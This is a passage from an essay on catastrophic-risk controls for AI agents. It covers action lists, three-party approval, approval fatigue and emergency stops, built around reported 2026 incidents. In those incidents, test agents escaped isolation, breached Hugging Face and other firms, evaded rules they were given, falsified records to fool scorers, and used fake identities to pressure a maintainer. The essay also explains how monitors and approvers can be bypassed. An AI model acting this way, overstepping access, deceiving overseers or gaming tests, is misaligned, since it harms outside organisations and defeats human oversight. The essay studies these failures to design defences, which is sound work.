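*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to ordinary practice. It takes a NIST scale for rating impact that already includes harm to the nation, widens it to society as a whole, and adds factors that could lead to catastrophe. Where nobody can measure a probability, it asks for a documented process that an auditor can check. This is practical, and it shows that extending existing forms can close at least some of the gap. But even thorough documents prove only that the organisation looked for the risk, and the system may still be dangerous.

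### The draft annex's non-tradeable rule

The draft annex forbids accepting any risk that is at least "Possible" in probability and "Severe" in magnitude, whatever the business case. The rule is attractive because a business case that omits 99% of the expected loss, as in the worked example, deserves little weight.

"Possible" and "Severe" are also the scores that bring a system under the annex. Read literally, the rule forbids every system the annex covers, so the annex's other controls would apply to nothing.

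The rule makes sense if the experts score each system twice. The first score would measure the inherent risk, before any special controls, and determine whether the annex applies. The second would measure the residual risk, with the controls in place, and determine whether the system may run. The grid agent might score "Possible" at first and "Unlikely" once it has independent relays and a limit on how many customers it can disconnect. A final version would have to state this explicitly and specify what evidence justifies the lower score. The operator will have a strong incentive to get the lower score, and one changed vote may be enough to produce it.

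Even with two scores, a fixed limit sometimes leads to the wrong decision by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. In the worked example, running the agent with the safeguard is worth $2 million a year to everyone combined, but a panel might forbid it. A defender of the limit could reply that the $2 million depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true risk is ten times higher, the same choice loses $43 million a year. A firm could easily find a favourable estimate when no data can contradict it, and a fixed limit removes the reward for doing so.

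Nuclear regulators also set limits, but theirs are numerical and allow some risk. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that an average person near a plant already faces. American regulators also use a benchmark of one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a hundred reactors would average one such accident per century, and the containment building should keep most of the radioactive material inside. The safety goals guide regulation but are not conditions in each plant's licence.

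These targets apply to residual risk, which is the risk from the plant with its safety systems working or failing as they would in practice. A regulator sets them, not the owner. Both features would improve the draft's rule. The numbers are harder to copy. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways an AI agent can go wrong. A target of 1 in 10,000 for the grid agent would therefore look precise, but nobody could check whether the agent met it.

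### Precedents in safety engineering

Engineers in other industries would recognise most of these requirements. Aviation has the "Swiss cheese model", in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Chemical engineers analyse layers of protection around a process, and biosecurity specialists speak of a "web of prevention". Ee and colleagues find that fields that use layered defences tend to share three features: failure has severe consequences, the systems are complex, and what will go wrong is hard to predict.

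The argument for separate controls applies quite well to a chemical plant. The plant's operator can't undo a toxic release, the release harms the neighbours, and a single plant may run for decades without one. So the contrast here is with the baselines for office IT, not with engineering in general. A process engineer would not be surprised that a shutdown system must be independent of the system it shuts down, but someone used to payroll databases might be.

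The older methods are harder to apply to AI systems than to a chemical plant. A plant has a known purpose and a known list of dangerous substances, while a general-purpose model has neither. Ee and colleagues note that a more powerful model may have dangerous capabilities that its developers would not have predicted from earlier versions. Safety engineers also rarely have to consider that equipment might act against the limits placed on it.

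### AI as normal technology

If other industries already manage harm of this kind, AI may not need a special category of controls. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of this position, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their analysis excludes military AI.

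Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between capability and power. They argue that a model, however capable, can cause a catastrophe only if it also has enough power over its surroundings, so people should concentrate on limiting that power. The methods they list are least privilege, access controls, monitoring, redundancy, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful competitor.

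Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail long before anyone trusts them with important decisions. In their example, a robot is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, and it will never be put in charge of a factory. Markets and regulators also put pressure on companies to make their products safe. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit, while Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has the best safety results. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this pressure has been weak in social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a product.

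*AI as Normal Technology* and the draft annex draw nearly opposite conclusions from the missing loss data. The paper calls catastrophe from a misaligned AI (one that acts against its developer's or user's intent) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The paper argues that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of an unfounded probability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction" and against trying to prevent all harm.

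The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, recommends resilience instead of restrictions on models. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, governments can track dangerous materials, and security experts can use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an AI system. Restrictions on models depend on a single chokepoint and fail once somebody else releases a similar model, which the paper predicts will happen within months.

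*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, reaches similar conclusions from outside the field. Its two writers have spent much of their careers on claims of environmental catastrophe. The article accepts that AI agents bring real risks, but argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than the alarm suggests.

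Much of this is compatible with catastrophic-risk controls. Both lists include limits on privileges and automatic suspension. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypasses normal government processes. A voluntary overlay for a utility that runs its own grid agent has only the first of these features. The non-tradeable rule fits their position less well, because it would let a panel stop a project on the basis of an unmeasurable score.

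Whether resilience will exist when it is needed is a harder question, and their own evidence is discouraging. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a report from 2019, before COVID, that warned of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. The reply to Thompson blames the poor state of normal policymaking and proposes to improve it. That may well be the best long-term answer, but a company deciding this year whether to release an agent has to plan for hospitals and power grids as they are now, and the weaker those are, the more it has to rely on the agent's own controls.

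The July incident is mixed evidence for the claim that bad behaviour will appear while the stakes are low. The behaviour appeared in a test, Hugging Face could repair the reported damage, and OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards. But the test reached an outside company's systems, so it was less isolated than its designers intended. Testing a system before trusting it protects outsiders only if the test is contained and the system behaves the same way in the test as it will in use.

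## When the AI system itself may work against the control

Ordinary security controls guard against harm from software that is faulty or that an attacker has hijacked. Controls for highly autonomous AI systems must also cover a third case, in which the system works as built and nobody has attacked it, but it pursues its task by means its operators did not permit.

Suppose the utility's grid agent is allowed to disconnect at most 5,000 customers with one command. If it misreads a sensor and sends a wrong command, the limit keeps the damage small. If an intruder hijacks it, the utility can shut the intruder out and reinstall the agent from a clean copy. But the agent might find that it can't balance the grid within its limit, notice that a maintenance account has no limit, and use that account. The utility then has no intruder to shut out, and a clean copy of the agent would probably do the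 same thing.

An AI agent can search for a way round a control, which a random fault cannot do. If there are 1,000 ways round a limit and engineers have blocked 999, a fault that hits one at random gets through one time in 1,000. An agent that tries them one after another will get through if it has enough time. Human intruders search too, but they usually start outside the network, while the agent starts inside it with a password that the organisation gave it.

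This doesn't require malice or a wish to escape. The agent only needs a task, an obstacle, and some skill at getting round obstacles.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access and got software packages through an internal service that they all shared.

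The behaviour began in May, during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open. On 8 May it tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

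On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the service unavailable, and responders discovered the administrator-level compromise the next day. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared password from new work and blocked the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

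The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production workers (the units that process users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the July message board at about 1,200. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly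 available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Several ordinary controls failed. Many agents shared one password, which weakened least privilege. The agents also defeated the network isolation. Monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the response did not go far enough, partly because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

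OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April.

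In these tests, a "configuration error" in the network isolation gave the models internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic also ran the tests without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect misuse) that it uses for released models. When it began its review on 23 July, the earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about three months.

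The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered on 28 July that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those attempts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* names GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

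AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI had not misconfigured anything, but Out-Law notes that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. General network monitoring caught the problem. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it, although the activity had begun three days earlier.

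AISI's rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is not comparable with Anthropic's rate of about one in 47,000 (three incidents in 141,000 runs). AISI counted attempts, most of them unsuccessful, by agents that were supposed to have internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins by models that were online by mistake.

### Comparison with the insider threat

The closest concept in ordinary security is the insider threat, an employee or contractor who misuses their access. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call misaligned models "a distinct form of insider threat". Their draft adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to SL5, the top level on a protection scale devised by the research organisation RAND. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of the danger from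 misaligned models, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to that danger.

Least privilege carries over well from ordinary security. An agent has no career or status to protect, so its operator can give it new permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards. But operators also have to account for indirect access. OpenAI's agents, for example, were not allowed to use the internet but could use a service that had access to it.

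Monitoring an AI system may be easier than monitoring an employee, because a developer can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, known as its chain of thought. But the volume of text makes this difficult. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents.

Separation of duties needs more care, because it relies on a second person having different interests and making different mistakes, and two copies of one model may share both. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and over 90% of them soon joined in. Copies do sometimes check each other. One agent asked the board for consent to email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access) and the first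 agent dropped it, though the email would have been sent from a computer that agents had already hacked.

Other measures against insiders depend on the insider being human. Thiergart and colleagues' draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, and vetting ranges from basic checks to interviews with the person and their references. A model has no past employers to contact, but its developer can test it. However, some models may recognise that they are being tested, and each new version needs testing again. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of computer systems became more common over part of one training run, so a good result early in training is weak evidence about the finished model.

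Deterrence is also of doubtful use against AI agents, because an agent risks at most the end of its run, whereas a corrupt employee risks prison. On the message board, agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One that thought its own chances were nearly gone reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but that changes the model, whereas deterrence is supposed to work without changing a person's character.

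Shutting down a model is more complicated than dismissing an employee, because other saved versions may exist. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another saved version and shut that down on 29 July. Agents can also leave things behind for others to use. On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left on the package service.

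Human insiders also need time to work. Less than 13 hours after the agents first ran their own commands at Hugging Face, they had administrator-level access across several of its clusters (groups of linked computers). A weekly log review is a reasonable way to catch an employee who copies a few files each night, but it would have been too slow to stop these agents.

Finally, there is only one copy of each employee. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would look for a way round a restriction if the job seemed impossible. A firm with 50 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing at least one such person. If one agent run in 10,000 does the same, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 20,000 runs is

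1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

A screening test that catches 99% of bad employees might be very good, but a test for a model has to find behaviour that occurs once in thousands of runs, because a model can be run that many times. OpenAI, for example, started tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs in July. Those runs were also not independent, since an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

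### Whether a well-run baseline would have been enough

A simpler reading is that these were ordinary security failures. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

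Much supports this reading. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June until it understood what the agents were doing, the July intrusion would probably not have happened. Separate passwords are standard practice. At Anthropic, a routine check that the test machines could not reach the internet would very likely have found the error.

| Incident | Control that failed | Would ordinary good practice have prevented it? |
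|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Shared password; network isolation that agents defeated; alerts that did not lead staff to stop the tests for good | Probably, if staff had kept the tests stopped |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Misconfigured network isolation; no standard monitoring | Very probably |
| AISI's test | No restriction on internet use, by choice; no explicit list of forbidden actions | Only in part, because AISI wanted the agents to be online |

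But a baseline alone would not have been enough for OpenAI, because NIST's baselines leave out insider threats. OpenAI also followed the normal repair routine in early July, much as an agency does after an audit finding. Staff found the compromise, fixed it, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed testing. Fixing one flaw at a time is a poor defence against agents that are still searching for others, and these agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed.

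The decision of 27 June also shows why it matters whom a control is meant to stop. When strange traffic on an ordinary network turns out to come from the organisation's own test, that is usually good news, because it means there is no intruder. This may be why the on-call staff let the test continue. But if staff regard the agent as a possible opponent, the same discovery is a reason to stop the test.

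Human security testers normally agree in advance on which systems they may attack. AISI should probably have given its agents a written list of permitted targets, but a list is only an instruction, and an agent may not follow it. OpenAI's agents had been told to use one specific flaw in each task and that any other approach would fail. METR found that they discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

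OpenAI writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", which seems right. The company has since begun to redesign its research environment. Most of the necessary controls are already in NIST's catalogue, but organisations have to select them with their own AI agents in mind.

In the Hugging Face case, the evidence is against a publicity stunt, which Out-Law says some commentators suspected. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, and the credentials OpenAI later recovered included two that Hugging Face had already replaced.

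### Unauthorised behaviour and motive

The records show fairly clearly what the agents did. It is harder to establish why they did it, because the evidence for that is mostly their written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading.

METR's reading of the transcripts found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, in July, that OpenAI's models might not have thought of their behaviour as cheating. A few agents limited what they did, and at least one refused to take part. Most went ahead, sometimes on the grounds that the task was impossible and their peers were already doing it. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

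OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of the agents' goal. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR used AI to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were classified as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither account suggests that they were trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

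Training is a plausible explanation. OpenAI found cases in which a model had cheated during training and been rewarded for it, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In one case, a model that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead.

Anthropic's models, by contrast, mistakenly believed that they were still inside a simulation, so their break-ins are evidence of unauthorised access but not of a willingness to attack real organisations. That belief made no difference to the victims, and a limit on network access would have protected them without anyone having to determine what the models believed.

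An agent's motive matters more for monitoring. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible for agents that openly discuss their cheating, but the same monitoring would be much less useful against an agent that was trying to deceive its overseers.

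AISI's incident is more worrying in this respect because the deception was aimed at a person. According to Scientific American, AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example yet of an agent acting against a real person in a sustained, potentially deceptive way without being specifically instructed to.

METR's conclusions are also less certain because its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They warn that its analyses often took the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

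### Test conditions and normal use

All three organisations removed some safeguards when testing hacking ability, to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI's agents lacked the classifiers, instructions and automatic review of its commercial products. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but not the usual classifiers and monitoring. Customers could not buy Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the configurations AISI tested.

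The tasks also encouraged cheating. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is strong evidence that normal deployment is much safer than the July tests, though nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the result.

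If one run in 50 caused a compromise under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 5,000, or 200 compromises in a million similar runs. The real number should be far lower, since most customers don't ask an agent to hack anything. But the behaviour began with a spreadsheet and some files that would not open, not with a hacking task, and broken links and missing permissions are common in office work.

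The reduction also doesn't apply to work inside the developer. OpenAI acknowledges that training and testing often run without its products' safeguards. The newest and least understood models therefore spend their first months where these safeguards are fewest, and the controls there have to work even if a model's training has failed.

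## Action limits, human approval and emergency stops

If an AI agent might work around its restrictions, its operator has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone, when a person must approve, and how to stop it. Under the unofficial draft annex of March 2026, the utility with the grid agent would list permitted, reviewed and forbidden actions and renew the list every 90 days. A person would check on the agent at least once every 24 hours. Where an action needs multi-party authorization, three independent parties would have to approve it over a channel that the agent can't reach. Staff would be able to halt the agent within 60 seconds, and circuit breakers would suspend it automatically when a measurement crossed a limit. Nobody could restart it without joint approval.

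### The nearest controls in NIST's catalogue

The NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, has a control related to each of these. The table lists the closest ones and the baselines that include them.

| Draft annex | Nearest SP 800-53 control | In which baselines | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of actions, renewed every 90 days | Least privilege (AC-6) and review of privileges (AC-6(7)) | Moderate and high | Lists actions as well as access; fixes the interval |
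| Human checkpoint at least every 24 hours | Time limit on unsupervised processes (SI-7(16)) | None | Requires a person; fixes the interval |
| Approval by three independent parties | Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) | None | Adds a third approver |
| Approval channel the system can't reach | Out-of-band channels (SC-37) | None | Keeps out the organisation's own AI system |
| Hard stop within 60 seconds | Incident handling (IR-4) | All three | Sets a deadline |
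| | Emergency shutoff (PE-10) | Moderate and high | Halts an AI system, not only the power to equipment |
| Circuit breakers | Automatic disabling of a system (IR-4(5)) and safe mode (CP-12) | None | Acts on the AI system's behaviour |
| Restart only after joint approval | Joint authorization (CA-6(1) and CA-6(2)) | None | Applies to each restart |

No baseline includes fail-safe procedures (SI-17) either, which specify what a system does when something breaks. These selections are still current, because NIST (2025) did not change the baselines when it updated the catalogue that August.

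The draft therefore differs from ordinary practice partly in which controls it selects. An agency that implements the whole high baseline will have least privilege, a process for handling incidents and a switch that cuts the power. It has to add the two-person rule, an out-of-band channel and a safe mode. The omission of the two-person rule is striking, because NIST lists five versions of it, including separate ones for changing a system's configuration, deleting backups and handling audit records, and puts none of them in a baseline. An overlay could select all of these controls without inventing new ones. NIST may do some of this itself, since its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) proposes a volume on single agents and groups of agents, with the whole series to be final in 2027.

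The remaining differences are in the numbers the controls specify and who they are meant to stop. Both need checking, because a control that specifies a precise number can still fail.

### The list of actions

Least privilege limits an agent's access, while the draft's list limits what the agent does with it. For the grid agent it might begin like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Disconnect up to 5,000 customers with one command |
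| Reviewed | Switch off a line that supplies a hospital |
| Forbidden | Use the maintenance account |

The draft also restricts an agent's ability to change itself or create new agents, which is a matter of containment.

No list will be complete, so the utility needs a rule for actions that nobody thought of. The safest rule is to forbid them until a person has put them in a category. Ordinary security already works this way in NIST's moderate and high baselines, which require organisations to block any network traffic or software they have not authorised. Extending the rule to an agent's actions is harder, because a useful agent often does things in ways its operator did not foresee. If the rule is too strict, staff will add broad exceptions until it no longer limits much.

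A list of single actions also misses harm that builds up over many actions. The utility serves 400,000 people. If each is a customer, 80 permitted commands, each disconnecting 5,000 customers, would cut off everyone. The list therefore needs limits on totals, such as a maximum of 20,000 customers disconnected at any time.

The 90-day renewal is no more frequent than the quarterly privilege review that many agencies already perform. An agent that takes ten actions a second takes about 78 million in 90 days. Renewing the list of permissions can show whether it still suits the job, but only software that checks every action can enforce it. That software has to run outside the agent. Otherwise the list is only an instruction that the agent can ignore, as OpenAI's agents ignored rules they had discussed. The utility should also review the list whenever it changes the model or adds a tool, since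 either change can make an old permission dangerous the same day.

### Human checkpoints

The catalogue's control on unsupervised processes lets each organisation choose how long they may run. NIST counts timers and automated responses as supervision, but the draft requires supervision by a person, with no gap longer than 24 hours.

Daily human reviews are too infrequent for a fast agent. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. If a reviewer had checked on them daily at noon and they had started at 1 p.m., they would have had that access by 2 a.m., ten hours before the next check.

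It is also unclear how much a reviewer could see. At ten actions a second, an agent takes 864,000 actions between daily checkpoints. A person who spends an eight-hour day reading one action every five seconds gets through 5,760, or about one in 150. If 20 of the day's actions were harmful and the reviewer read a random sample of that size, the chance of seeing even one of them would be

1 − (1 − 5,760/864,000)^20 ≈ 0.125, or 12.5%.

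A reviewer could save time by reading a summary, but one written by the agent may leave out the part that matters. If another model writes it, the reviewer relies on that model, as METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A daily checkpoint makes more sense as an expiry date. If permissions run out every 24 hours unless a named engineer renews them, an agent stops automatically when its engineer has left the company or everyone has forgotten the experiment. The engineer doesn't need to read 864,000 actions for this to work. To find harmful actions, it would be better to require a checkpoint when the agent's effects reach a set limit, such as the tenth disconnection of the day, however many hours have passed.

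### Approval by three parties

Multi-party authorization is meant for actions that are too dangerous to leave to the agent or to one employee. A utility could build it in four steps:

1. The agent sends its command to a gateway, a program that the agent can't alter, and the gateway stores the exact text.
2. The gateway sends that text to the approvers over a separate network.
3. Each approver who agrees signs the text with a physical security key.
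4. The gateway carries out the command only if it holds three valid signatures for exactly that text, all given within the last hour.

The separate network is there because an agent that can write to the approval system could forge an approval or change a command after people have approved it. The agent might also pose as a colleague, much as agents in AISI's test used fake identities. Ordinary security also uses out-of-band channels, which are routes apart from normal traffic, such as a physically separate network or even the post. Those channels usually keep out intruders, but here the channel must also keep out a system that the organisation deliberately installed.

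The conventional two-person rule defends against corrupt insiders. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of the NIST control, suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. A third approver also makes collusion harder, because a corrupt employee then has to persuade two others.

Extra approvers help less when a request is misleading. Suppose each approver misses 30% of harmful requests, independently of the others, and one harmful request in ten comes with an explanation so misleading that nobody who relies on it could spot the harm. The second column of the table leaves out the misleading explanations, and the third includes them.

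| Approvers who must all agree | Harmful requests approved, independent mistakes only | Harmful requests approved, with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% |
| 10 | Almost none | 10% |

Adding more approvers after the third gains little. The utility would do better to give one of the three a separate source of information, such as direct readings from the substations, so that this person doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The approvers' independence within the organisation also matters, because three managers whose bonuses all depend on the same launch have the same reason to say yes.

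Availability is easier to fix. If each approver is reachable 95% of the time, three named people are all reachable 85.7% of the time (0.95³). If the utility trains five people and accepts approval from any three, enough of them are reachable 99.9% of the time.

Some commands are too urgent to wait for approval, even when the approvers are reachable. Under an older version of NIST's control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. In the current wording, as copied by myctrl.tools, NIST only asks organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization in such cases. The newer version is better for AI agents, because an automatic exemption for emergencies would let an agent get round the rule by describing any command as urgent. The utility can instead approve a small set of emergency actions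 beforehand, such as isolating a line that is on fire, and let the gateway check the sensor readings itself.

### Approval fatigue

The most common objection to human approval is that people stop paying attention. After hundreds of harmless requests, an approver tends to click "yes" without reading. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring approval for every action partly for this reason.

Evidence from AI agents is recent and comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. Approvers therefore get very little practice at refusing, though the high rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests may well be harmless.

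*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't measure whether they intervene at the right moments. Programmers can also undo most mistakes, so the same style of supervision would be riskier for an agent controlling a power grid.

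Experiments on human attention give more direct evidence about error rates. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading an agent's commands is a different task, but harmful commands should be even rarer than one in a hundred, so the 30% figure in the table of approvers is not especially pessimistic.

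Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automated aids in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found that both experts and novices rely too much on them. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent this overreliance, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The finding about teams counts against treating three approvers as three independent checks.

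A better solution is to ask people for fewer approvals. Suppose the grid agent makes 1,600 requests a day, two of them harmful. One officer working eight hours has 18 seconds for each. If an automatic filter decides all but 20 requests and passes those 20 to the officer, including both harmful ones, the officer has 24 minutes for each, and one in ten is harmful. Based on the miss rates in the image experiment, the officer's miss rate would fall from at least 30% to about 16%.

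The filter will make mistakes of its own, though. If it wrongly clears 20% of the harmful requests, the overall miss rate is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.16 = 0.328, or about 33%,

which is slightly worse than the 30% for an officer without a filter. With these numbers, the filter has to wrongly clear fewer than one in six harmful requests to be an improvement. That comparison is a little unfair to the filter, because the officer would probably miss more than 30% when reading a request every 18 seconds. But an operator that installs a filter still needs to measure what it lets through.

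Operators can also measure how often human approvers let harmful requests through. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A utility could likewise add fake harmful requests to the approval queue, as long as the gateway discards any that an officer approves. An officer who has approved four of the last ten fakes needs a shorter queue or reassignment to other work.

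These measures might not have prevented the mistake of 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. The staff looked at the case and judged it wrongly, and there is no sign that they were tired of alerts. Approvers therefore also need to know what kind of behaviour is dangerous.

### The hard stop

A hard stop lets people halt all of an AI system's operations from outside it. The nearest conventional control, incident handling, covers preparation, detection, containment, removal of the cause, and recovery, but sets no time limit for containment. The draft adds a limit of 60 seconds.

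An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 600 in 60 seconds. Whether this matters depends on what the actions can do. The greatest possible harm before the stop is

actions per second × seconds until the stop × greatest harm per action.

The grid agent can disconnect 5,000 customers with each command. At ten commands a second, it would disconnect all 400,000 in eight seconds, 52 seconds before the stop takes effect. A 60-second stop would be fast enough only if another control slowed the agent down. To keep the number of disconnected customers below the draft's threshold of 100,000, the gateway would have to pass fewer than 20 such commands a minute.

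People also need time to notice the problem. If the engineer on duty takes four minutes to see an alarm and decide to press the button, and the 60 seconds begin only then, the agent has five minutes in total. The gateway would have to allow fewer than 20 commands in that time, or less than one every 15 seconds. This limit still assumes a prompt alarm. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it, but the agents had been active for three days.

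The deadline for the stop, the speed of the agent and the size of each action must be set together, because an operator who chooses any two can calculate the third. A limit on the total effect of the agent's actions is even better. If relays prevent the agent from disconnecting more than 20,000 customers at once, that limit holds whether the stop takes six seconds or sixty.

The definition's requirement to stop "all" copies is also hard to meet. In July OpenAI had to stop many copies of its agents, and later found another saved version of the research model. Sending each copy a request to quit will miss any that nobody listed, and it relies on the agents to obey. Cutting off something every copy needs is safer. For the grid agent, operators would withdraw its credentials at the gateway and block its network connection, using a separate line from the one that carries the agent's commands.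 The copies may keep running for a while, but they can no longer switch any grid equipment.

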